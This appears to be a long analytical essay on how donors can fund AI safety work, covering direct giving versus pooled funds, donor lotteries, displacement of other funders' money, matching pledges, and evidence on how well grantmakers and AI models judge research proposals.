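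The comparison with shares supports funds less than it seems to, because there is no index fund for grants. Ordinary investors can buy a fund that tracks the market and needs no talented manager. A donor who delegates still relies on somebody's picks, and weak feedback makes it hard for professionals to learn too. The anonymous donor partly accepts this. AI safety has fewer funds to choose from than global health, their managers disagree more, and their records are harder to assess.

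### The case for choosing alone

Mowshowitz has written guides for individual donors since 2024, when he published *The Big Nonprofits Post* after his second round as an SFF evaluator. In the 2025 edition, he urges readers to decide for themselves which causes matter and which strategies work, rather than defer to him or anyone else. He says they shouldn't fund an organisation they think is pushing for bad policy, even if he would.

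This matters in AI safety because informed people disagree about what helps. One commenter on Longview's post thought that every grantmaker except SFF was much closer in outlook to Paul Christiano than to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of these two researchers, Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless development stops, while Christiano is more hopeful about making it safe. If the commenter is right, a donor who agrees with Yudkowsky would find most of these grantmakers' grants unappealing.

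In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens wanted a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He found no grantmaker he trusted enough to rely on, and SFF, which he trusted most, doesn't advise individual donors. So he reviewed organisations himself, though he admitted he wasn't qualified to evaluate AI policy groups. His leading candidates included MIRI and PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns. A fund manager might have been a better judge of how well these groups were run, but a manager who opposed a ban would have used that skill to choose among projects Dickens didn't want.

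Mowshowitz also advises donors to give where they have local knowledge. If a well-known project looks excellent but is still short of money, other funders have probably seen it and held back, and a donor should ask why. The donor has less reason to worry about a project they know nobody else has heard of. The anonymous donor draws the opposite lesson, that a project may approach a donor because better-informed donors have already found its flaws. Which of them is right depends on how the donor met the project, so a researcher the donor has supervised for a year is a safer choice than a founder who sent an email.

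Independent donors can also correct mistakes that the main funders share. In his post on Lightcone Commons, Mowshowitz warned that new donors will by default give a lot of money to cautious, bureaucratic regranting organisations that tend to make the same mistakes. Individual donors can correct these only if they think for themselves, since people who read the same forum and copy the same guide will share mistakes too. A fundraiser who replied to Longview also argued that charities become less stable when most of their income comes from a few large funds.

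Individual donors can make some gifts that funds cannot. Non-profits cannot pay for election campaigns or advise donors on them. US law also caps what one person can give to a candidate, so a donor of ordinary means can matter as much as a billionaire. *Preparing for a Flush Future*, an EA Forum post about the expected new money, suggests these capped gifts may become relatively more valuable. Longview mentions that some European policy groups prefer European donors. A private donor who supports a researcher does not have to worry, as Parikh did, about legal trouble for CEA. Mowshowitz particularly recommends unconditional gifts to talented individuals, because having to justify their work to funders distorts it. Anonymous donors support his own writing on those terms.

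Mowshowitz's guide lists his own non-profit, Balsa Research, first and his blog second, and he discloses long-standing ties to his top recommendation, Lightcone Infrastructure. He also had too little time to investigate every organisation properly, so a donor who copies his list is relying on someone else's incomplete research. He calls regranting organisations a reasonable choice for people who don't want to do much research, especially if they are giving small amounts. A *Donation guide* for AI safety donors also treats a fund as a good fallback, but adds that donors who study the field may find projects that big grantmakers miss.

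### How good must the donor's own choice be?

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows why the size of the gift matters. Suppose a donor spends 40 hours choosing a grant and values that time at $2,000, while a fund would deduct 5 percent and take none of the donor's time. If the time is worth as much as $2,000 of the fund's grants, the donor's choice breaks even when each dollar does this many times as much good as a dollar the fund grants:

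0.95 + ($2,000 ÷ size of gift)

With $5,000 to give, the donor must match the $4,750 the fund would have granted and make up for $2,000 of time. The $5,000 therefore has to do as much good as $6,750 in grants from the fund, or 1.35 times as much good per dollar as the fund's grants.

| Gift | Fund would grant | With the donor's time added | How good the donor's choice must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $950 | $2,950 | 2.95 times |
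| $5,000 | $4,750 | $6,750 | 1.35 times |
| $40,000 | $38,000 | $40,000 | 1.00 times |
| $500,000 | $475,000 | $477,000 | 0.954 times |

For gifts below $40,000, the donor has to choose better grants than the fund does for giving directly to be worthwhile. Above that, the donor can choose slightly worse grants and still achieve more than by giving through the fund. If the fund deducts nothing, the donor has to choose better grants whatever the size of the gift, though only 0.4 percent better at $500,000. For small gifts, the hours the donor spends choosing matter far more than the fund's fee. A donor who can choose where to send $5,000 in five hours, at the same $50 an hour, only has to choose as well as the fund.

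The model leaves out tax relief, the time it takes to pick a fund, anything the donor learns, and the chance that a gift displaces another funder's money. It also fixes research time at 40 hours, although someone giving $500,000 could sensibly spend much longer and choose better as a result.

Donors cannot observe how their choices compare with the fund's, so the low threshold for large gifts can mislead them. If the $500,000 donor's choices are half as good as the fund's, giving directly does as much good as $250,000 in grants from the fund. The fund would have granted $475,000 after its 5 percent fee. That $225,000 difference matters far more than the fee or the 40 hours.

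### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery gives a small donor a chance to act as a large one. For example, ten people each put in $5,000, and a random draw selects one of them to decide where the whole $50,000 goes. Each donor has a 10 percent chance of directing $50,000 and a 90 percent chance that someone else decides where their money goes. On average, each directs the same $5,000 they put in, so no donor expects to subsidise the others.

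The lottery saves research time. If the ten donors each spent 40 hours choosing separately, they would use $20,000 worth of time to give away $50,000. In the lottery, only the winner does the research, which takes $2,000 worth of time. By the same formula, the winner's choice then has to be only 0.99 times as good as the fund's, compared with 1.35 times for each donor alone. The winner can also give the money to a fund if they find nothing better.

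Carl Shulman announced the first donor lottery in *Donor lotteries* (2016), and Paul Christiano backed it with his donor-advised fund. Eighteen people put in between $100 and $5,050 each, for a total of $45,650. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won the draw in January 2017, which used a public random number from a US government agency. Later pots were as large as $2 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on donor lotteries.

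Before its last lottery, Giving What We Can (2024) called lotteries one of the most effective ways for smaller donors to give. It held the draw in January 2025 and ended the programme that April to focus on its giving pledge. It reported 16 lotteries totalling $4.7 million since 2018, and said it was looking for another organisation to take over (*GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives*, 2025). Friends can still run a lottery informally, as Shulman suggested, by drawing a name and letting the winner choose where everyone's money goes.

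Shulman thought donor lotteries were most useful for reaching about $50,000 to $500,000, and unsuitable for donors whose money matters a lot to a small organisation. A group with a budget of $50,000 would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a one in ten chance of $100,000. A lottery could also do damage if another entrant won and used the larger sum to support something harmful more effectively. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* added that one winner will probably support fewer projects than ten separate donors would.

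Jeff Kaufman (2022), in *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, accepted the arithmetic behind donor lotteries but still thought them slightly harmful on balance. He argued that friends who ask a keen donor where to give want advice, and hearing that the donor entered a lottery and lost doesn't help them choose. Some will think the donor gambled the money away. Kaufman also doubted that winners would do the extra research. He had once had enough to give to justify a lot of research, but he did little, and it never changed his mind.

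*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, objects that a lottery chooses its grantmaker by luck, while a fund chooses one for ability. In the comments, one critic doubted that 40 hours of research would let a random winner beat an EA Funds manager, and thought it might take 500. At $50 an hour, 500 hours would cost $25,000, an eighth to a quarter of the $100,000 to $200,000 the critic expected a winner to direct. The post also notes that no winner had published an account of their choices since the 2018–2019 lottery.

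Another commenter replied that the winner doesn't need to outperform anyone. Donors who were going to research their gifts anyway can do the same amount of good on average with a tenth of the effort. This is a good reason for them to enter, but not for someone who would otherwise have given to a fund in five minutes, because that person has no research time to save.

### Small donors, insiders and newly wealthy AI employees

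For someone with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to give, the main burden is research time, so the best options are those that take an hour or two. One is to give to a fund. In late 2026 the main choices are the Transformative AI Fund, the ARM Fund or a regrantor on Manifund. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund also takes small gifts, but it may hold much of what it receives after September until it finishes its 2027 evaluations.

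The other quick option is to support an organisation the donor already knows. One commenter on Longview's post thought that three-figure donors may do much of their good by influencing other people, and that one organisation's work is easier to talk about than a fund's. The commenter also noted that US donors of a few thousand dollars often don't itemise their tax deductions, so they lose little by supporting a campaign or a person that a charity could not easily fund. Either way, the decision shouldn't take long. The anonymous donor has watched young people agonise over how to split $500 among 20 recipients, and calls this overthinking.

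A donor who works in AI safety has already done much of the research, so they may need only a few hours rather than the 40 in the model. Longview's example of a good direct gift is $30,000 for an acquaintance to test a promising idea. The anonymous donor believes some of their best gifts were personal choices, but they made these only after years of learning about an area, and with a minority of their money. Many of their best gifts came from asking grantmakers which projects they liked but could not fund, for example because of urgency or a conflict of interest. Private donors have no conflict-of-interest rules to follow, so asking a grantmaker is also a useful check on gifts to friends.

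An employee of Anthropic or OpenAI may have millions to give but very little free time. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* reports that employees of leading AI companies say they each get up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes donors in this position who retreat into their work or give to the first credible organisation with a good pitch, and predicts that most will open a donor-advised fund. Letting someone else choose the grants saves time and can also protect a rich donor's friendships. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn created SFF largely so that he could truthfully tell people he didn't control the decisions.

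Anthropic's donation matching also favours funds over some direct gifts. *Preparing for a Flush Future* reports that the company matches only gifts to 501(c)(3) organisations, at three to one for early employees. If the company adds $3 to each $1, an unmatched gift to a lobbying group or an individual researcher must do four times as much good per dollar to compete. A gift to a fund inside a charity should qualify for the match, and the fund can still pay the researcher.

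These employees know the industry well but have a stake in it. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that he would be enthusiastic about employees using their money to improve their own industry, which they know better than anyone. An EA Forum commenter quoted in the same article expected them to avoid funding groups that threaten the industry. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies' executives and from people it works with on major risk decisions.

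Giving through a fund doesn't remove this conflict, because the money still comes from AI shares. If most employees chose the same large fund, its managers' views would gain even more weight in the field. An employee with millions to give could instead split the money among several fund managers, or several evaluators at Lightcone Commons, who disagree with one another and with the company. They could also set aside a small part for projects they know first-hand.

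## Does a donation to a fund add money or replace someone else's?

Suppose a research project needs $100,000, and a large funder is willing to pay whatever other donors don't. If a small donor gives $20,000, the large funder pays $80,000 instead of $100,000, and the project still ends up with $100,000. This is displacement, which forum writers call "funging". The gift still has an effect, because the large funder now has $20,000 to spend elsewhere. If the funder spends that money on a project that is 90 percent as good, the gift does 90 percent as much good as the donor hoped. If the funder keeps the money for ten years, or spends it on something the donor opposes, the donor may regret the gift.

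If the large funder can't pay because its policy rules out that kind of grantee, or won't because it doubts the project, the project gains the full $20,000. That might pay a researcher for ten weeks instead of a year. But if other people have already given $80,000 and the project can't start with less than $100,000, the last $20,000 allows the whole project to go ahead.

Donors rarely know whether the large funder would fill the gap if they didn't give. If a donor giving $20,000 puts that chance at 60 percent, they should expect their donation, on average, to add $8,000 to the project and save the large funder $12,000.

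A gift to a pooled fund can displace money twice. The fund's large backers may give it less, and the fund's grant may then replace someone else's grant to the same project. Until 2023, Open Philanthropy supported the Long-Term Future Fund with fixed grants. Fund manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), acknowledged that under this arrangement an extra $1 from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give $1 less. Zhang also listed some of the fund's best grants, but warned that any one of those projects would quite probably have been funded elsewhere in some form. If 30 percent of the money is offset at each stage, 49 percent of a gift reaches grantees as new money.

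### Waiting for someone else to pay

Funders who know that their donation may replace someone else's have a reason to hold back. GiveWell's 2014 post *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she will give her money to something else, and Bob would do the same. Each therefore does best by keeping quiet and waiting, and meanwhile the charity gets no money from either.

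GiveWell faced a real version of this problem that year, when a donor said privately that they would give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million well and planned to steer other donors' money to SCI until it reached that amount, but the donor wanted SCI to have $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the $1 million towards its target, SCI would get $6.3 million, the same as without the donor. If the donor had stayed silent until everyone else had given, SCI would have got $7.3 million.

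GiveWell set the target halfway between the two totals, at $6.8 million, so half of the donor's gift was new money for SCI. One reader suggested weighting the totals by how much each side was giving, which would have added only about $230,000. Even under GiveWell's more generous approach, SCI received $500,000 less because the donor was honest.

### Ways to share the cost

A few large funders can agree among themselves who pays what. Lightcone Commons automates this by splitting each bill in proportion to the funders' budgets. Another reader of GiveWell's post suggested that Alice could pay for the first charity alone while Bob paid for whatever they jointly ranked second, which works if they have similar values.

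A foundation can't negotiate with thousands of small donors, so it needs a rule. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three rules for Good Ventures' grants to the charities GiveWell recommends. The economist Nageeb Ali suggested a compromise as a fourth rule in GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016). The table applies all four to the $100,000 project, with the $20,000 gift as the only other donation.

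| Large funder's rule | Project's total without the gift | Total with the gift | What the gift adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then fill the remaining gap | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Pay half, whatever others do | $50,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| Pay half, wait, then pay half of what is missing | $75,000 | $85,000 | $10,000 |
| Match each donated dollar | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If a large funder waits and fills whatever gap is left, the project is guaranteed its money, but small donors have no reason to contribute. Ali thought small donors might take a couple of years to notice this, since people in experiments also adjust slowly when incentives change. Matching gives small donors the strongest reason to contribute, but it lets them decide how much the large funder spends and on what.

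GiveWell chose the fixed half share for 2015, with an exception for needs that it thought too important to leave unfunded. Those needs came to $24.9 million. Half of a longer list of good opportunities came to about $44.4 million, and GiveWell recommended the larger sum. It announced the grants before December, when most individuals give, so that donors would not have to guess what Good Ventures would do.

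GiveWell chose half somewhat arbitrarily so that it wouldn't appear to base Good Ventures' share on what it expected others to give. An EA Forum post, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that Good Ventures was so much larger than the other donors that its fair share was probably above 80 percent. In AI safety, splitting by budget would leave small donors almost nothing to pay for. If Coefficient Giving and the two funds clearly open to small donors split the $100,000 project in proportion to what each gave in 2025, Coefficient would pay about $98,000. Its share would also shrink whenever small donors gave more, so some of their money would again replace Coefficient's.

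A fixed share works less well when needs carry over from year to year. Suppose nobody fills the rest of the project's gap, and the large funder pays half of whatever remains each year. The $20,000 gift makes next year's gap $20,000 smaller, so the large funder pays $10,000 less that year and $5,000 less the year after. By then, the gift has saved the large funder $15,000, or three quarters of the gift. This matters less for the small, urgent grants that pooled funds often make. If nobody pays a researcher's rent this autumn, the researcher takes another job and no gap remains next year.

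Good Ventures dropped the half share in 2016. It began setting its budget for GiveWell's charities based on its total giving and priorities rather than the size of the charities' funding gaps.

### What economists have measured

Economists call this problem crowding out. In the simplest model, donors care only about how much money a cause gets in total. If the government taxes them $1 and gives it to the cause, they reduce their own gifts by $1. Real donors may cut back less, because many also get satisfaction from giving, which economists call "warm glow".

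In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), James Andreoni and Abigail Payne used several years of records from more than 8,000 US charities to estimate how government grants affected private donations. They found that each dollar in grants reduced donations by about 75 cents. Nearly all of the drop came from charities cutting back their fundraising after they got a grant, rather than from donors choosing on their own to give less.

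Evidence from government grants to ordinary charities is only a rough guide to AI safety, where donors follow one another's decisions closely. But EA Funds behaved similarly, making its large public appeal in 2023, when Open Philanthropy stopped guaranteeing it a fixed amount.

For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 previous donors to a US non-profit and randomly chose which letters offered to match donations. The offer raised donations per letter by 19 percent, before counting the matching money, so about $100 of every $119 donated in response to these letters would have come in without a match. Offering $2 or $3 for each $1 donated worked no better than offering $1.

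### Open Philanthropy's match in 2023

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a matching offer to both the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. For six months, it would add $2 to each $1 donated, up to $3.5 million per fund. A fund that raised $1.75 million from donors would receive the full match, for a total of $5.25 million. A $1,000 donation therefore seemed to give the fund $3,000.

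That figure is right for the fund but too high for the field. Open Philanthropy expected that it would otherwise spend the matching money on other grantmaking projects in the same part of its portfolio. The match moved $2 from those projects to the fund, so its value depends on how the two compare:

- If Open Philanthropy's other projects did 80 percent as much good per dollar as the fund, a $1,000 gift was worth $1,400 to the field ($3,000 for the fund, minus the $1,600 that the other $2,000 would have been worth).
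- If they did equally well, the gift was worth $1,000.
- If they did 20 percent better than the fund, the gift was worth only $600.

Linch's best guess was that the fund's grants were about as good as Open Philanthropy's own, which makes the real multiplier about one.

The fund itself may have gained less from each gift than the matching offer suggested. It expected about $700,000 in donations over the six months without any special appeal, enough to secure 40 percent of the match. By mid-September it had received or been credibly promised about $1.1 million, and donors had used up the match by 21 December, more than a month before the deadline. In hindsight, each gift before then used matching money that a later gift would have used, so an extra $1,000 added only $1,000 to the fund, except to the extent that early gifts encouraged other people to give.

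The EA Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by that date, and EA Funds expected some of the offer to go unclaimed. An extra $1 donated to this fund therefore probably did bring in another $2, so the advertised multiplier was more accurate for it than for the fund that attracted more money.

Open Philanthropy might also have supported the Long-Term Future Fund without a match. It provided 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022, when the fund paid out $12 million. If income and spending were similar, that was about $4.8 million, or $2.4 million for six months. By that measure, the fund might have expected roughly two thirds of the $3.5 million anyway. A small donor's $1 still added about $1 to the fund, even if someone else would have claimed the match, while under the earlier fixed grants it might have added nothing.

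### SFF's matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund made $9.71 million of its 2025 recommendations conditional, as matching pledges that pay out only as recipients raise money elsewhere. Of this, $8.83 million was new pledges to 29 recipients, and the rest was money Speculators had already awarded. Each recipient chose its own deadline and matching rate. MIRI could claim up to $1,392,000, dollar for dollar, by the end of December 2025. FAR AI chose a rate of 25 cents per dollar, so it had to raise $2,876,000 to claim its full $719,000.

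To claim all $8.83 million in pledges, the recipients needed to raise about $15.4 million from other donors, or $1.75 for each dollar pledged. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's argument for pledges relies on this outside money. According to its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 has more impact than a plain grant of $100,000.

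But recipients don't have to show that the pledge attracted any donations. SFF counts gifts that arrive between the announcement and the deadline, even if donors promised them earlier or had never heard of the pledge. Grants from large foundations count too. A recipient can exclude a regular donor from the match but doesn't have to. An organisation that already raises $3 million a year could claim a pledge like FAR AI's without finding any new supporters, in which case the pledge would work like an ordinary grant paid late.

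If the pledges raised outside giving by the 19 percent that Karlan and List found, about $2.5 million of the $15.4 million would be new. That is 28 cents for each dollar pledged, compared with $1.75 if all of it were new. The true figure could be quite different, because Karlan and List studied people responding to fundraising letters, while a single large foundation could supply most of what an AI safety group needs to raise. SFF does not appear to have published how much of the pledged money recipients claimed.

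In December 2025, a $1,000 gift to MIRI would bring in another $1,000 from Tallinn's match only if MIRI was otherwise going to fall short of its $1,392,000 target. Even then, Tallinn might have spent that money on something similar if he hadn't given it to MIRI.

Pledges also affect who gets money, because SFF's software gives an advantage to applicants who ask for one. It calculates how much the evaluators would value a grant alone and how much they would value the grant plus the outside money needed to claim it, then multiplies the applicant's value curve by the ratio of the second to the first. If an evaluator values a $100,000 grant at 100 points and a further $100,000 from outside at 80, the ratio is 1.8, so the software counts each dollar to that applicant as doing 1.8 times as much good.

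The software takes into account that recipients may claim only part of a pledge, but SFF describes no similar allowance for outside money that would have come anyway. A lower matching rate requires more outside money and so earns a bigger boost. Applicants with generous supporters therefore gain most, because they can choose the 25-cent rate and claim the pledge with donations they already expected. FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure chose that rate, and together they account for $9.1 million of the $15.4 million. They may simply have wanted a reason to look for more donors, which is one of SFF's aims for the programme.

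The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept the pledges for 2026, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman, an SFF evaluator, liked the idea but called the implementation a mess. SFF explained the details to evaluators only at the very end, and Stein-Perlman expected that several had left the default settings unchanged.

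### Projects that Good Ventures leaves to others

A gift is least likely to replace Good Ventures' money when it goes to projects that Good Ventures won't fund. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. It said that its leaders lacked the capacity to engage with so many areas and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It hoped other donors would fund that work.

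The announcement didn't list the areas. In the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), one commenter named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, gene editing and digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally). Moskovitz wrote in the same discussion that his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money. He felt responsible for what he funded but could not get to know every grantee.

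Some of the excluded projects were in AI safety, the field Moskovitz most wanted to support. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone Infrastructure, and that the policy looked more like a blacklist of methods and associations than a shorter list of causes. Moskovitz replied that he had tried to make finer distinctions and failed, so he had to cut in "broad strokes". He would rather miss some good projects than keep answering for ones he didn't believe in.

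Donors who want to cover these gaps can look for a specialist fund, such as the private one Longview has run for digital sentience. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* also points to a gap in grant size, since a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Stein-Perlman thought SFF's evaluators paid too little attention to such gaps. Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible funders to skip the organisations it fully supports and fund good projects that it won't.

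But these gaps can close. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, over twice the previous year's amount, so its staff can now offer those donors projects that Good Ventures declines. A donor working from the 2024 list could easily pay for something that already has a backer. Several funds trying to fill the same gap can also displace one another's grants.

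A funding gap doesn't show that a project is good. Good Ventures left some areas for reasons unrelated to quality, but Coefficient's staff also turn down projects because they think the work is weak. A gift to a project they rejected for that reason is very likely to add money but may still achieve nothing. Fund managers can help distinguish these cases if they know why the larger funder said no.

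The engineer's $1,000 would probably add money to the Transformative AI Fund, whose team believes it could use several times its seed grant. But the launch announcement doesn't name the donor of that grant or say whether that donor will top the fund up to a fixed total. If the donor does, the engineer's $1,000 would mostly replace money the donor would otherwise have given.

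## How well do these funds choose, and how fast?

Even if the engineer's $1,000 adds money to the Transformative AI Fund, it does good only if the fund chooses well. Outsiders have little evidence of whether it does. Managers expect a few large successes to make up for many grants that achieve little, so a fund's record depends on a handful of projects, and luck can make it hard to judge the managers' skill.

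Suppose two funds each make 20 grants a year, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2025. At Fund A, one grant in 50 is an outstanding success. Fund B chooses twice as well, with one in 25. In one year, Fund A has a 33 percent chance of at least one outstanding success, and Fund B has a 56 percent chance. Even after ten years and 200 grants each, there is about a 15 percent chance that Fund A would have at least as many outstanding successes as Fund B. This assumes that people recognise outstanding successes.

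The pool of applicants also changes. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications when he first evaluated for SFF in 2021 but found plenty in 2024 and 2025, so the same evaluator would probably look better in the later rounds.

Funds also report on their own performance, and they seldom track the projects they reject. A donor who sees a grantee succeed therefore can't tell whether the project would have gone ahead without the grant, or whether a rejected project did better.

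### What a sound evaluation would compare

In the summer of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers raised the score a project needed for funding from 2.5 to 2.9. An evaluator could trace projects that scored between 2.5 and 2.9 before and after the change, then ask reviewers who didn't know which had received grants to judge what each had produced. The difference between the funded and rejected projects would show roughly what the money achieved for borderline projects, although some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere.

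That comparison would not show whether the managers could tell good projects from mediocre ones. An evaluator could test this by checking whether grantees who scored 4 later did better than those who scored 2.5. Comparing one fund with another is harder, because both would have to score the same applications in advance. No AI safety fund appears to have published any of these comparisons.

### What became of the early grants

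The closest thing to an independent evaluation is Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which is more than five years old. Sempere searched the web for traces of 23 grants the fund had made at least two years earlier and rated each against what one might have expected of it.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
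| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent and found it disappointing at first sight, but thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks. The table suggests a slightly higher rate, with the grants in the top two rows making up 41 percent of the money and 48 percent of the number of grants. The six grants with little information make a larger difference. The success rate by money would be 41 percent if all six failed and 76 percent if all six succeeded. When Sempere followed up on some grantees with no visible output, he found that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

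The ratings also don't measure how much good a project did. Robert Miles received $39,000 for his videos on AI safety. They averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant as more successful than expected, but could not tell whether viewers became researchers or donors, and the videos' value depends on that. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000. Its organiser said the grant kept it open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's account.

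Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did noticeably better. But a fund that supported only people with a track record would miss those who can't afford to build one unpaid.

Sempere left out five grants because of conflicts of interest, and kept most of the individual ratings private to avoid embarrassing people who had taken a reasonable risk. Some of the fund's managers saw the private version and found it useful. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar evaluation. The review covers less than 3 percent of the grants the fund eventually made, and the fund changed a lot afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a comparable review of its later grants.

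Other programmes do follow up. ACX Grants, which the blog Astral Codex Ten runs for projects of many kinds, reports on its grantees after one to three years. An entry in its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a researcher on gender equality who, since the grant, has held visiting posts at three universities, advised the World Bank and given a TED talk. This is more than most AI safety funds publish, but it doesn't show how much she would have done without the grant.

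### Would other experts choose the same projects?

If nobody can measure results, a donor can still ask whether competent judges agree. SFF's published tables are easy to misread on this question. For example, MIRI's 2025 figures, $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track, give the impression that one group of experts strongly favoured MIRI and the other had little interest in it.

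The same figures could come from evaluators who agree completely about MIRI. For example, one evaluator on each track might value each dollar of MIRI's first $1.5 million at 8 and each further dollar at 3. The Main evaluator has enough other projects valued at 9 to use up their whole budget, while the Freedom evaluator's next-best project is valued at 6. The algorithm then has the Freedom evaluator pay MIRI the full $1.5 million and the Main evaluator pay nothing. Even if the Main evaluator had money left, they would value MIRI's next dollar at only 3.

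Conflicts of interest may also have contributed. Two of the six Main Track evaluators, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, work at MIRI, and SFF's 2021 rules would have barred both from funding it. Funding for other grantees was split just as unevenly between tracks. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $1,423,000 from the Main Track and $77,000 from the Freedom Track. SFF warned that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinction between tracks was less meaningful. The table gives only the amounts, not the evaluators' value curves, which would show how much they actually disagreed.

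A better test has people judge the same proposals separately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside their discussion pair. Random choices would match about 50 percent of the time.

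| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

On their own, the researchers agreed hardly more often than chance. Talking to a partner didn't raise their overall agreement with people outside the conversation. Agreement was clearly above chance only for the judgements they felt strongly about after discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the total. So when a grant committee reaches a consensus through discussion, a different committee might well have reached another one.

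Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to see why people disagreed. In 23 percent of cases, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. The cause was more mundane in about a third of cases, where someone had misread the proposal (17 percent), didn't know about earlier work (9 percent), or shared their partner's confusion about the text (6 percent).

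Real grantmakers may agree more often than this. They see the applicant's record and can call a referee, while these researchers had only the text and about six minutes per proposal. The proposals also all came from one model, so they probably differed less in quality than real applications do. But rejecting hopeless applications takes little skill, and a fund's hard choices are between projects close to the threshold, where agreement is likely to be lowest.

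### Can AI models screen applications?

Baig and colleagues tested whether AI models could judge proposals as well as people do. They used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly and gave scores at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time. Most of the others scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although these two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way.

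The models made mistakes that would matter to a fund. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69 percent of pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. A funder that used such a model to sort replies to a call for proposals might favour applicants who repeat the call's language.

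A model that agrees with experts on 60 percent of pairs makes a poor filter. If a fund with 1,000 applications used it to discard the lower-scoring half, the fund would lose about 29 of its experts' top 100, assuming that the model's scores and the experts' scores both follow a bell curve. At 77 percent agreement, the fund would lose three or four. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary applications, because the 92 pairs were clear cases.

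The test measures agreement with experts, though, and the experts may be wrong. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. For now, funds would do better to use AI models to find earlier work or point out passages an evaluator has misread than to reject applicants. This could prevent some of the mundane disagreements while leaving the decision to a person.

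### How many applicants succeed?

| Programme | Applications | Funded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | Not given | 327 | 37% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% |
| Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | Below 8% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | More than 100 | 8 | Below 8% |
| SFF main round, 2026 | About 200 after an earlier filter | 115 | About 58% |

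The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate was 50 percent, excluding applications rejected at the initial screening. Bergal's figure of 30 percent covers a slightly different period. At either rate, the fund accepted applications several times as often as the programmes with single-digit rates. Acceptance rates depend on who applies and how much money is available as well as on the standard applied, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the fund was less careful.

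Competition for Alignment Project funding was much stiffer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Of the shortlisted applicants, 59 percent were funded.

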